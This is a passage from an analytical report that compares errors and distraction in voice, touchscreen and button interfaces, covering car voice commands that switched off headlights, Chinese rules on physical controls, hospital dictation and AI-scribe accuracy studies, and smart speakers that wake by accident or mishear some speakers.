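The cars that failed are more informative. Citing the car news site CnEVPost, Ismail reports that most cars blocked a specific request to turn off the headlights, but some accepted a vague request to turn off "all" lights. The engineers had apparently foreseen the danger and guarded against the obvious wording, but they seem to have overlooked a command that included the headlights in a larger group. This kind of gap is more serious with a language model, which accepts far more wordings than any engineer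 can list in advance. A rule based on the state of the car, such as one that prevents the headlights from being turned off while the car is moving, covers wordings that nobody thought of.

Volvo's EX30 has a rule of this kind. According to Volvo Cars' *Driving lights*, the driver can turn the lights off, or reduce them to position lights, only when the car is parked, and the automatic mode comes on when the car starts to move. The driver selects these modes on the display, so this protection doesn't require a headlight knob. The manual describes choices on the screen, but if the software applies the same rule to every command, it would also block a misunderstood voice request. The rule also blocks a deliberate or mistaken tap, which the Z20's update may not.

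A rule as strict as Volvo's prevents the driver from switching off the lights even while rolling slowly across a campsite. It also relies on the car correctly detecting that it is parked. These drawbacks seem minor for headlights, but they could be more serious for a function that a driver sometimes needs to switch off in motion, such as a malfunctioning driver-assistance system.

### China's rules on physical controls

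China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was already planning to bring back physical controls. According to Caixin Global's timeline, it published a draft standard on 12 February, thirteen days before the crash. The ministry's notice, as relayed by GMT8 Press (2026), listed indicators, windows and the activation of driver assistance among the functions that would need a physical control.

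*China* (2026), a clause-by-clause summary by the Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research (IGARR), is the closest English guide to the official text. The draft revises GB 4094, a mandatory national standard that had mostly covered the symbols on a car's controls and warning lights. Clauses 4.1.11 and 4.1.12 add requirements for physical controls, and a new Chapter 7 sets a transition period. The summary has no item on voice commands, and the only item that mentions headlights is about the high-beam control and its markings.

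By late August the standard had its final number, GB 4094-2026. The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026) reports that the standard requires physical controls for 19 functions. Each control must have a fixed position and a surface at least 10 millimetres square, and must work when the power fails. The last requirement would help a driver whose screen or voice system has frozen.

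Headlights are probably not among the 19. heise online's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions* lists indicators, hazard lights, the horn, gear selection, driver assistance, windscreen heating, windows, the emergency call system and a shutdown button for electric cars. Haberler's *Çin, kritik araç fonksiyonlarında fiziksel düğme zorunluluğu getiriyor* (2026), a Turkish report from July, adds wipers but not headlights. Roepel (2026), in *China Is Ditching Touchscreens For Essential Controls In New Cars*, includes "lighting", but that may mean only indicators and hazard lights. Roepel still described the rules as a draft in September.

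Sources also disagree about when the rules start. AutoTechInsight's *China plans to mandate physical controls for specific vehicle functions* gives 1 July 2026, and City News Service, writing in March 2026, also expected the rules to start that July. Heise online, Haberler and Roepel give 1 July 2027. The later date is more credible because the ministry was still collecting comments in February 2026 and carmakers need time to redesign dashboards. It also matches The Next Web's more detailed account, in which applications for new models must comply from July 2027 and models with existing approval from January 2028.

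A separate proposal from October 2026 addresses the Z20's problem more directly. According to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026), four ministries want key functions "such as lights and wipers" to keep physical controls. Carmakers would also have to analyse how innovative designs could fail in complex and extreme conditions, and leave out designs that don't meet the standards. The analysis ought to cover what happens if the voice system turns everything off at night. From 1 January 2027, carmakers would have to submit more technical detail when they seek approval for a new model.

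A required button would have helped the driver recover, but it wouldn't have stopped the voice system from misunderstanding the command and switching the headlights off. To prevent that, the rules would have to cover what a voice system may do. City News Service reports that further standards, expected in 2027, will do so for headlights, braking and steering. They would either bar spoken commands from switching off these functions while the car is moving, or require the driver to confirm the command and then press a button or move a stalk. This plan is best treated as provisional, because City News Service is the only source for it and was probably wrong about the July date for the other standard.

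The second option would be a much stronger confirmation step than a spoken "yes". A driver who has asked for the reading light and hears "Turn off all lights?" might agree out of habit. Having to move the headlight stalk would give the driver another chance to notice that the system has selected the wrong light, and would put the driver's hand on the control that can reverse the command.

European safety ratings don't call for physical headlight controls either. According to The Next Web, Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety stars, now expects physical controls for five functions: indicators, hazard lights, the horn, wipers and the emergency call. A carmaker that omits these controls can lose a star, whereas one that ignores the Chinese standard can't sell the model in China.

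### Distraction by voice, touchscreen and button

The argument for voice control in cars is that drivers can keep their eyes on the road, and manual interfaces have caused crashes. City News Service describes a 2020 German court case about a Tesla Model 3 driver who looked away in the rain to adjust the wiper speed in a touchscreen menu. The car left the road and hit an embankment and some trees. The touchscreen worked as intended, but giving the command took the driver's attention off the road.

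City News Service also cites measurements by Britain's Transport Research Laboratory. Drivers looked away from the road for an average of 12 to 15 seconds per task with touchscreens, compared with 4 to 6 seconds for similar tasks with buttons. American guidelines for built-in displays limit looking away to 12 seconds in total and two seconds for a single glance, so the average touchscreen task would reach or exceed the total limit.

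The most recent measurements for voice come from Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. They recruited 32 people to drive on public roads in Maryland while talking to Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant. Two of the five researchers work for Google. To measure mental load, they put a small device on each driver's collarbone that vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver had to respond by pressing a switch on one finger. More missed vibrations indicated a greater mental load.

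| Task while driving | Vibrations missed |
|---|---|
| Following a route on the screen | 28.7% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% |
| Single exchange with Gemini Live | 44.5% |
| Longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43.0% |
| Checking sums while memorising words | 52.3% |

Talking to the assistant was about as demanding as a phone call, and clearly more so than following a map. Average glances at the screen stayed below two seconds in every task. Drivers spent the least total time looking at the screen during the single exchange, the task most like a command, but their glances were longest on average. That may be because they had to tap the screen twice to start the assistant. A car that responds to a wake word would avoid those taps.

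Monk and colleagues cite large studies of everyday driving in which looking at and handling devices raised the risk of a crash, but hands-free conversation did not. Drivers may compensate for a conversation by slowing down or leaving more distance. These studies are the strongest evidence in favour of voice, though they concern conversations that can't change anything about the car.

The new experiment had no touchscreen or button condition. In a 2023 study, which Monk and colleagues summarise, voice demanded the least visual attention of several interfaces but didn't consistently reduce mental load compared with manual ones. Across these measurements, touchscreens are the most distracting of the three. The order of voice and physical buttons is less certain and probably depends on the task. Entering a destination by voice probably saves the driver a lot of looking away from the road, but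 switching off a reading light by voice may save very little, because a driver can often press a familiar button without looking. *A Survey of Driver Distraction and Inattention in Popular Commercial Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) also credits the clear feel of steering-wheel buttons with helping drivers recover from errors.

The formula for expected harm leaves all this out because it counts only wrong actions. In a moving car, giving a command puts the driver at risk even if the system carries it out perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this risk amounts to one unit of harm per command on a touchscreen and half a unit by voice, and that a sudden loss of headlights at speed does 10,000 units of harm on average. Voice then prevents half a unit of harm per command, but loses that advantage if one command in 20,000 turns off the headlights. With an interlock like Volvo's, voice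 keeps the advantage. Voice may have no such advantage over a button that the driver can find by touch, and then even one blackout in a million commands would make voice more dangerous.

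## Hospital notes typed, dictated and written by AI

To compare how often voice and manual interfaces go wrong, researchers need to count the errors when people enter the same information both ways, because a single crash can't show error rates. They have done this several times in hospitals, where doctors type their notes, dictate them to speech recognition software or let a language model write them from a recording of the visit.

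A medical note is a record rather than a command, so a wrong word in it does nothing until somebody reads it and acts on it. That is perhaps days later, which leaves time for a review that the driver on the dark highway didn't have. These studies can show how often each method produces errors, what kinds, and how many survive a check. They show less about severity, because the researchers mostly judged how much harm an error could have done and didn't follow patients to see whether it did any. The boundary between records and commands isn't sharp, because a hospital's electronic record also accepts orders for tests and drugs, and in some experiments clinicians steered the software by voice.

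### Dictation against the keyboard

The closest comparison comes from two experiments with emergency clinicians in Sydney. The team ran the first in 2015 and published it in 2017. Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera repeated it with improved software and reported both sets of results in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition* (2018).

Each experiment had 35 participants, who worked in a commercial record system. They did a randomly chosen half of their tasks with keyboard and mouse and the other half with the help of Dragon, a speech recognition program. In a simple task, they assigned themselves to a patient and wrote an assessment. In a complex one, they looked up the patient's vital signs, added a diagnosis, placed an order and wrote a discharge note.

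| | 2015, keyboard | 2015, speech | 2016, keyboard | 2016, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, simple task | 112 s | 131 s | 126 s | 127 s |
| Mean time, complex task | 170 s | 202 s | 192 s | 224 s |
| Errors other than typing errors | 32 | 138 | 26 | 137 |
| Of these, potential for major harm | 13 | 50 | 9 | 43 |
| Typing errors | 213 | 252 | 86 | 64 |

After the first experiment, the researchers suspected that a poor technical setup had put speech at a disadvantage. They identified 33 problems, installed newer software, moved the record system to a more reliable network and rewrote the voice commands so that they worked from any screen. Eleven kinds of error disappeared, including entries for the wrong patient, and speech was no longer slower for simple tasks. But the number of errors made when using speech hardly changed.

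Most of the gap came from the technology. In the second experiment, 98 of the errors with speech involved the software or its connection to the record system, compared with one error with the keyboard. The clinicians' own actions accounted for 36 errors with speech and 24 with the keyboard. Clinicians left out more when they used speech (21 omissions against 3), but carried out about as many steps wrongly with either method.

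The difference in errors with potential for major harm came entirely from simple tasks, where there were 35 by speech and one by keyboard. In complex tasks there were eight by each. Thirty-five such errors among 35 clinicians may well come from one recurring fault that affected nearly everyone. If so, fixing that fault would have removed most of the difference.

A language model would probably correct many of this old software's speech recognition errors. But some of the problems Hodgson and colleagues list had little to do with recognizing words. A spoken instruction to open part of the record could lead to the wrong page or nowhere, and text could end up in the wrong field. The researchers concluded that speech may suit entering long passages of text better than moving around the system and choosing items, the parts of the job most like giving commands.

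### Fewer errors left in dictated notes

An experiment by Blackley and colleagues, summarised in *Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)* (Avendano, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict the Sydney results. Typed notes contained an average of 2.9 uncorrected errors, mostly minor misspellings, and dictated notes 1.5. The dictated notes were also longer, at 321 words against 181, so typing produced about 1.6 errors per 100 words and dictation about 0.5.

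Blackley and colleagues counted only the errors that remained in the finished note, while the Sydney study also counted errors that the clinician had already corrected, such as a misheard word or a wrong patient. In the formula for expected harm, the Sydney figures are closer to how often errors occur, and Blackley's are closer to how often they go uncaught. Dictation can produce more errors but leave fewer in the finished note if people correct more of what the software gets wrong.

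The studies also differed in their tasks and participants. Blackley's ten physicians had used speech recognition for at least six months and wrote ordinary notes, whereas the Sydney clinicians also had to work through menus and fields. Misspellings rarely matter to a patient, but a speech recogniser tends to write correctly spelled wrong words, which a spell checker won't flag. A typed note with twice as many errors as a dictated one may therefore still be safer.

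A third experiment helps separate the speaker's errors from the software's. In *Effect of Speech Recognition on Problem Solving and Recall*, Chen, Lyell and colleagues (2020) had 50 university staff and students answer a simulated health assistant's questions about diet and exercise. Speaking took more mental effort than typing, and more time on complex tasks. But error rates didn't differ significantly, and the median for complex tasks was 11 percent with both methods. The researchers checked the spoken answers against recordings, so they didn't count the software's recognition errors as the speaker's. They also saw most participants double-check their answers before speaking. This evidence suggests that speaking doesn't make people much more error-prone, and that the extra errors in Sydney are best attributed to the system.

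### What review removes from a dictated note

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues tracked errors through every stage of review in 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. A pharmacy or medical student made a reference transcript by playing each recording repeatedly at different speeds.

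The researchers called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through matters such as billing.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 8,161 | 468 (5.7%) | 64% |
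| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 461 | 41 (8.9%) | 15% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 328 | 21 (6.4%) | 8% |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of errors by 94 percent and the number of clinically significant ones by 91 percent. The physicians then removed only 29 percent of the remaining errors, but about half of the remaining clinically significant ones. These figures are net of errors the reviewers introduced, as when a transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him". The results suggest that transcriptionists, who listen to the recording, notice wrong words of any sort, while physicians are more likely to notice medical mistakes.

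An earlier study by the same team found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, so the software's draft had about 16 times as many errors as typing. Reviewers would have to remove 94 percent of them to match the typed notes, and the transcriptionists removed almost exactly that share. By the time the physician signed them, the dictated notes had fewer errors per word than the typed ones. The comparison is rough because the notes came from different studies. With Blackley's higher rate for typing, 1.6 errors per 100 words, reviewers would need to remove only 78 percent. On either figure, dictated notes can end up with fewer errors than typed ones despite starting with far more, but only if the reviewer is very thorough.

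The physicians did not always review their notes thoroughly. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a row of question marks, which the physician is supposed to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. If doctors sign notes without noticing such conspicuous marks, they will probably miss many wrong words that look normal.

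Zhou and colleagues point out that many hospitals now have physicians edit the software's draft themselves. Physicians no longer wait for a transcriptionist, but they also lose the reviewer who caught most of the errors. In a study of breast-imaging reports that Zhou and colleagues cite, 23 percent of reports made with speech recognition contained a major error, compared with 4 percent of reports transcribed by a person.

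A busy doctor will probably miss at least as many errors as someone whose only task is to find them. When two annotators independently marked a sample of 33 notes, each missed about 22 percent of the errors the other found. Most of the missed errors were small changes to ordinary English words, but a fifth concerned clinical information.

### Notes written by a listening program

An *AI scribe* changes the doctor's job more than dictation did. It records the conversation between doctor and patient, and a language model turns it into a structured note for the doctor to edit and sign. A doctor who dictates "no fever" knows those words should appear in the note. With a scribe, the doctor hasn't chosen the words, so they have to check for errors by remembering the visit and deciding what a good note would have contained, which is a much vaguer standard.

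Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the quality of these notes. The first came from the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for military veterans. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing who had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case.

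The gap varied greatly between visits. Federal Practitioner, a publication for clinicians in US government service, reports that the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI tools 20.3 for a visit about acute back pain. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives scores of 42.2 and 34.8 for a visit about chest pain in which both speakers wore masks, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a heart failure appointment. In the two visits with accented speech, the differences weren't statistically significant.

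One recording had background noise, and the coverage mentions wider gaps for noise and masks. By elimination, the noisy visit was almost certainly the one about back pain. If so, the tools' worst result probably reflects poor speech recognition as well as poor note-writing. But the clinicians listened to the same noisy recording and wrote some of their best notes from it.

The second study, *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, compared one AI scribe's notes with those that clinicians wrote by hand during 49 real encounters at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. The scribe worked from raw audio without speaker labels, and nobody edited its notes. Assessors scored the four standard parts of a note: what the patient reports, what the examination finds, the assessment and the plan. The AI notes were better in 48 encounters and equal in one. Their average overall score was 4.9 out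 of 5, compared with 2.9 for the handwritten notes. The estimated rates of moderate to severe errors were at least five times as high in the handwritten notes.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the AI with. The American clinicians wrote their notes from recordings, outside a working clinic, whereas the South African clinicians wrote by hand while seeing patients. The American notes earned 77 to 88 percent of the available points in the three visits with published scores, and the handwritten South African notes earned 58 percent. The two scales aren't interchangeable, but an AI tool will look better when compared with a hurried handwritten note than with a careful typed one.

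The baseline can't explain everything, because the AI scores differed just as much. The South African scribe earned 98 percent of the points, while the American tools averaged between 41 and 70 percent in those three visits. Noise and masks probably account for some of that gap, as does averaging over 11 products, which hides how well the best one did. The American researchers' contracts prevented them from reporting results for particular vendors. A hospital that chooses its scribe carefully may do much better than the average.

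The measures also differ. Notes score higher on the American scale if they are well organised, brief and useful, so a rambling note with no false statements would lose points. The South African study also graded errors by severity, which is closer to measuring risk. A scale that rewards completeness may favour a program that can draw on every word of the conversation over a doctor who writes down only what the next doctor will need. However, a scribe can't record an examination finding that the doctor saw but never said aloud. If the assessors worked from the recordings, they could have mistaken such a finding in the handwritten note for an invention.

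The most useful baseline for choosing between a manual and an AI interface is the hospital's current practice. The South African result is more relevant to a busy hospital that still keeps handwritten notes. The American result better shows how far the tools fall short of what a clinician can do with enough time. Neither study tested AI drafts that a doctor had edited, which are what normally go into the record. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no current research had examined such notes.

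### Omissions, inventions and their severity

A pilot at the University of California, Davis, comes closer to ordinary use. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. They rated 356 of these drafts, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. For each error, a physician estimated the potential harm if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

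| Type of error | Drafts with this error | Rated 4 or 5 | Share rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 | 11% |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | 22% |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | 15% |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 50% |

Omissions were the most common type of error, but invented details were twice as likely to be serious. Nineteen drafts (5.3 percent) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft added an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly recorded the patient as having diabetes. A third left out what the patient had said about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

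Many of the milder examples are the kind of plausible error that worries people about AI interfaces. One draft reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram, and another listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. These errors wouldn't look strange to someone who hadn't been at the visit, so the main protection is that the doctor was there.

Two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem. But if serious errors were as common in the unrated drafts as in the rated ones, the pilot produced about 400 drafts with a serious error in two months. The physicians would have had to catch them all during their normal work.

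It is unknown how many errors the physicians caught. The vendor's figures for 960 notes show that physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 15 percent of the notes (143) untouched. More than 15 percent of the drafts apparently needed no correction, so leaving that many untouched was not necessarily careless. If the untouched notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, seven or eight of them went into the record with one. The true number is probably lower, since physicians would tend to leave good drafts alone.

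The pilot's error rates probably understate the problem, because the physicians could report only what they noticed. Anderson led a 2025 study of five AI scribes in which the average case contained three errors that could have done at least moderate harm, according to Federal Practitioner. That is roughly eighteen times the rate at Davis, where the physicians reported 59 errors rated 3 or higher in 356 drafts, or about one for every six drafts. Some of the gap must come from different products and definitions, and the Davis form counted each type of error only once per draft. But a gap that large suggests that doctors miss many errors in drafts of their own visits, even when asked to look for them.

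The drafts came from 2024 software. Current AI scribes probably make fewer errors, but doctors may also become less alert when errors are rarer, as seemed to happen to the programmers who checked a coding agent's work.

### When the interpreter makes the error

A scribe can also pass on errors that a person made. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three medical students acted out five visits as an English-speaking clinician, a Spanish-speaking patient and an interpreter. The script contained 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Two commercial scribes generated notes from the recordings, and 11 of the errors appeared in the first scribe's notes and 12 in the second's.

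The result depended mostly on who was speaking. When the interpreter misreported the patient, the error reached the note in 8 of 10 cases with one scribe and in all 10 with the other. When the interpreter misreported the clinician, the error reached the note in only 3 cases with the first scribe and 2 with the second. Omissions reached the note most often, followed by substitutions and then additions.

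The study had no human comparison, which makes these figures look worse than they are. A clinician who speaks no Spanish and writes the note by hand can record only what the interpreter says, so we should expect nearly every mistake the interpreter makes about the patient's words to end up in the note. But when the interpreter left out a child's wheezing and a yellow crust on a rash, one of the AI scribes recovered both from the original Spanish.

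The scribes also turned the interpreter's omissions into denials, which is worse than repeating errors. One patient said he didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in one ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and a scribe wrote that there were "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said. In another visit, the clinician asked about black stools and bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both scribes recorded that the patient had denied both symptoms. Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding, and a doctor who reads such a denial has little reason to ask again.

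A correct note can hide an error too. A clinician told a patient to take two tablets of Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both scribes wrote six, so Rabotin and colleagues reasonably counted this as an error that didn't reach the note. But the patient had heard four, and anyone who later read the record would assume the patient had the right instructions. The note is similar to a voice assistant that repeats the speaker's request instead of describing what the machine did.

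### How Ontario approved its scribes

If the safety of AI notes depends on review, health systems need to know how many errors the drafts contain and make sure that somebody reads them. Ontario did neither very well, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy AI scribes. Before approving them, it sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes.

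All 20 products made errors. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found", when the recordings mentioned neither. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These figures count products that made at least one error, so they don't measure how often a doctor would see an error. A scribe that gets a single drug wrong in two notes counts the same as one that gets many wrong. The test may also have been too lenient. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but nothing prevented a vendor from running a recording several times and submitting the best result.

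The evaluators noticed these errors, but the accuracy of the notes was worth only 20 of 530 points, or 4 percent, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30 percent. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval.

Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Doctors had guidelines to review the notes, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding a confirmation step.

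A required confirmation would be better than none because it would at least show who is responsible, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone had read the note. The physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study had signed the notes that still contained rows of question marks. It would be more useful to ask the doctor to confirm particular details, such as each drug and dose, shown next to the part of the recording they came from. A wrong drug would then be much harder to overlook, but this wouldn't help the doctor notice a symptom that the note left out.

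### Which errors reviewers miss

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than inventions because the rest of the note still reads coherently. This is plausible, because a doctor who remembers the visit may notice an invented diagnosis on the page but would have to recall an omitted detail unprompted.

The dictation study can be used to test part of this claim. For each type of error, dividing the number in the signed notes by the number in the software's drafts gives a rough survival rate.

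| Type of error in dictated notes | In the software's draft | In the signed note | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in place of the original words | 574 | 12 | 2.1% |
| Added words | 2,200 | 81 | 3.7% |
| Words misheard because of unclear speech | 1,489 | 58 | 3.9% |
| Missing words | 2,829 | 133 | 4.7% |
| Any error in a diagnosis | 175 | 18 | 10.3% |

Missing words survived more than twice as often as nonsense, but only slightly more often than ordinary misheard words. The difference is in the direction Topaz suggests, but smaller than one might expect. The transcriptionists could listen to the recording, though, which makes a missing word fairly easy to notice. Doctors who check an AI scribe's note from memory have no recording to compare it with, so omissions probably survive much more often in their notes, although no study here measured this.

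The most worrying errors that reached signed notes were those that left a normal-looking medical statement. One physician dictated oxycodone, a strong opioid, to be taken every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it, which left an ordinary-looking prescription to take the drug around the clock. "Grown mass" for "groin mass" also reached a signed note, but a reader would probably work out what it meant.

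Inventions are harder to judge because, although the Davis physicians found them in more than a tenth of drafts, the number they missed is unknown. An invented instruction to take aspirin should surprise the doctor who never gave it. An invented denial of a symptom is much easier to miss, because doctors expect notes to contain long lists of symptoms that the patient doesn't have. These false negatives may be the most dangerous plausible errors in AI notes, since they look routine and make the next doctor less likely to ask about the symptom.

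### People invent things too

The assessors at Groote Schuur found invented statements in the handwritten notes as well as the AI notes, and those of moderate or greater severity were more frequent in the handwritten ones. The handwritten notes also contained eight seriously distorted statements, compared with one in the AI notes. A tired doctor can write down a normal examination result out of habit, or include a detail remembered from the previous patient. Electronic records make such errors easier, because a doctor can fill in a template or copy yesterday's findings with one click. Zhou and colleagues mention research that found more errors in electronic records than on paper, possibly for this reason.

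At the two lowest grades of severity, the AI notes contained 20 inventions and the handwritten notes four. The AI added many small things that probably didn't matter, while the clinicians made fewer additions but more of the harmful kind. Counting only how often each source invented something would therefore have ranked them the wrong way round for safety. But these counts come from only 49 encounters, and another scribe or another hospital could reverse them.

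If moderate to severe errors are five times as frequent in handwritten notes as in AI notes, as the South African result suggests, clinicians would have to find and correct four out of five of their own errors to match unreviewed AI notes.

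## Voice assistants at home

Unlike a dictation tool that a doctor chooses to use, a smart speaker processes sound all day and can act on speech that nobody addressed to it. In 2020, before Amazon and Google rebuilt their home assistants around language models, researchers measured how often this happens. Their measurements help separate the effects of voice control from those of the newer AI.

### Commands that nobody gave

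A smart speaker detects its wake word with a small recogniser that scores how closely incoming sound matches "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo, which scored sound from 0 to 1 and woke above 0.57, or above 0.43 while it was playing music or in a call. Lowering the threshold makes a speaker miss fewer real requests but wake by accident more often.

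They then put eleven smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, with a light sensor on each speaker's indicator light. They played 13 samples of English audio, each a day long, including television series, newscasts and recordings of people reading aloud. Each sample ran twice. The researchers replayed every suspected trigger ten times, and two reviewers checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word.

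| Wake word | Accidental activations in 312 hours of audio | Hours of audio per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 197 | 1.6 |
| Alexa (Amazon) | 99 | 3.2 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 77 | 4.1 |
| Amazon (Amazon) | 57 | 5.5 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 7.3 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 16 | 19.5 |
| Hey Siri (Apple) | 8 | 39 |

Many triggers sounded like the wake word. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" woke the speaker set to "Computer", and "a city" woke the device that responds to "Hey Siri". A car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa.

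All the major manufacturers had added a second check, in which a larger recogniser on the company's servers listens for the wake word again. The server check repeated the speaker's error in roughly half of all cases, but in only 8 of 197 for Cortana. So although the Cortana speaker woke most often, it was among the least likely to go on to process a command.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix series to seven smart speakers in an insulated cabinet and filmed the speakers' lights to detect activations. They ran the test twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The highest rate was 0.95 accidental activations an hour, for one Echo Dot during one series, *Riverdale*. Across all the series, each of the three worst devices in the American test had between 51 and 54 different accidental activations, or about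 one for every two and a half hours of dialogue. That rate overstates what to expect in a single evening, because it combines two rounds and most of the activations happened in only one.

The two studies differ on which devices are worst. Apple's HomePod had 51 accidental activations in the American test and only 8 in the soundproof chamber, although the chamber test used more than twice as much audio. Schönherr and colleagues counted only triggers that worked again on replay, which would have excluded many of the erratic ones that Dubois and colleagues recorded. Software updates may explain some of the remaining difference. The ranking of brands is therefore unreliable, but in both studies the worst devices activated by accident about once every two or three hours of nearly continuous talk. Most homes have less talk than that, at least when the television is off.

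A conversation in the next room can activate a smart speaker by accident, but a light switch changes only when something touches it. The formula for expected harm leaves out these accidental activations because it uses the number of errors per command. Even if a household never speaks to its smart speaker, the evening news can still activate it. For a voice interface, the total therefore has to include the expected harm from accidental activations, which grows with the hours of speech in the room.

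Accidental activations usually do little harm through the devices in the house, because the words after a false wake word rarely form a valid command. The more common harm is to privacy. In Dubois and colleagues' test, the longest tenth of the HomePod's accidental activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture part of a private conversation. A speaker that listened only while someone held down a button would avoid nearly all accidental recording, but the person would have to walk over to it and have a free hand.

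### Who gets misheard

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five leading commercial recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the recognisers got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, according to the abstract reproduced by We Count, a project of the Inclusive Design Research Centre. The researchers therefore traced the gap to the recognisers' acoustic models, which process the sounds of speech, and recommended more diverse training recordings.

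Current products have lower error rates than these. But Laskar and colleagues used synthetic speech, so the small loss of accuracy they found is weak evidence about people whose words the older recognisers often got wrong. A lower average error rate also doesn't by itself close the gap between Black and white speakers. If both of the 2020 rates fell by three-quarters, Black speakers would still have almost twice as many words misrecognised.

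*Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed*, a Consumer Reports review, found that the old Alexa regularly failed to understand the reviewer's five-year-old son, who pauses, repeats words and says "um". Alexa+ understood him almost every time, probably in part because its language model can make sense of an untidy transcript.

When a recogniser has trouble with someone's speech, repeating the request may not help. Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* describes its writer saying "Clow-dia" to Siri three times before giving in and using the American pronunciation, "Claw-dee-ah". She has since stopped using Siri. If a recogniser failed at random on one request in five, three attempts in a row would fail less than 1 percent of the time, but when the first attempt fails because of how a person pronounces a name, the third is likely to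 fail too.

These errors are correlated across one person's requests rather than across many machines, so an average is misleading. In a family of four, an error rate of 5 percent could mean 1 percent for three people and 17 percent for the fourth, who might reasonably prefer the switch. The same person may also set off the speaker by accident more often, since Dubois and colleagues noticed many accidental activations when dialogue was in Spanish, heavily accented or quiet. Schönherr and colleagues found no notable difference between women's and men's voices.

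Manual controls exclude people too. A light switch works regardless of accent, but not for someone who can't reach it, and a phone app is little use to someone who can't see the screen. Without a voice interface, even an imperfect one, these people may have to ask somebody else to turn on the light.

### The conversation that an Echo sent to Seattle

In 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, were talking at home about hardwood floors when their Echo recorded them and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees. The employee phoned from Seattle and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. They had one in every room, controlling the temperature, lights and security. KPBS's *Amazon Echo Recorded And Sent Couple's Conversation* (2018), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, quotes Amazon's explanation, which has four steps:

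1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke.
2. The system took the next part of the conversation as a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. It matched more of the conversation to a name in the couple's contacts, and asked aloud whether that was right.
4. It took something else that they said as "right", and sent the message.

Amazon called this string of events unlikely. If each of the four steps had a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening, and the steps were independent, the chance of all four would be one in a hundred million. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, puts the number of Alexa devices today at over 600 million. At those odds, one such opportunity per device would still produce about six misdirected messages.

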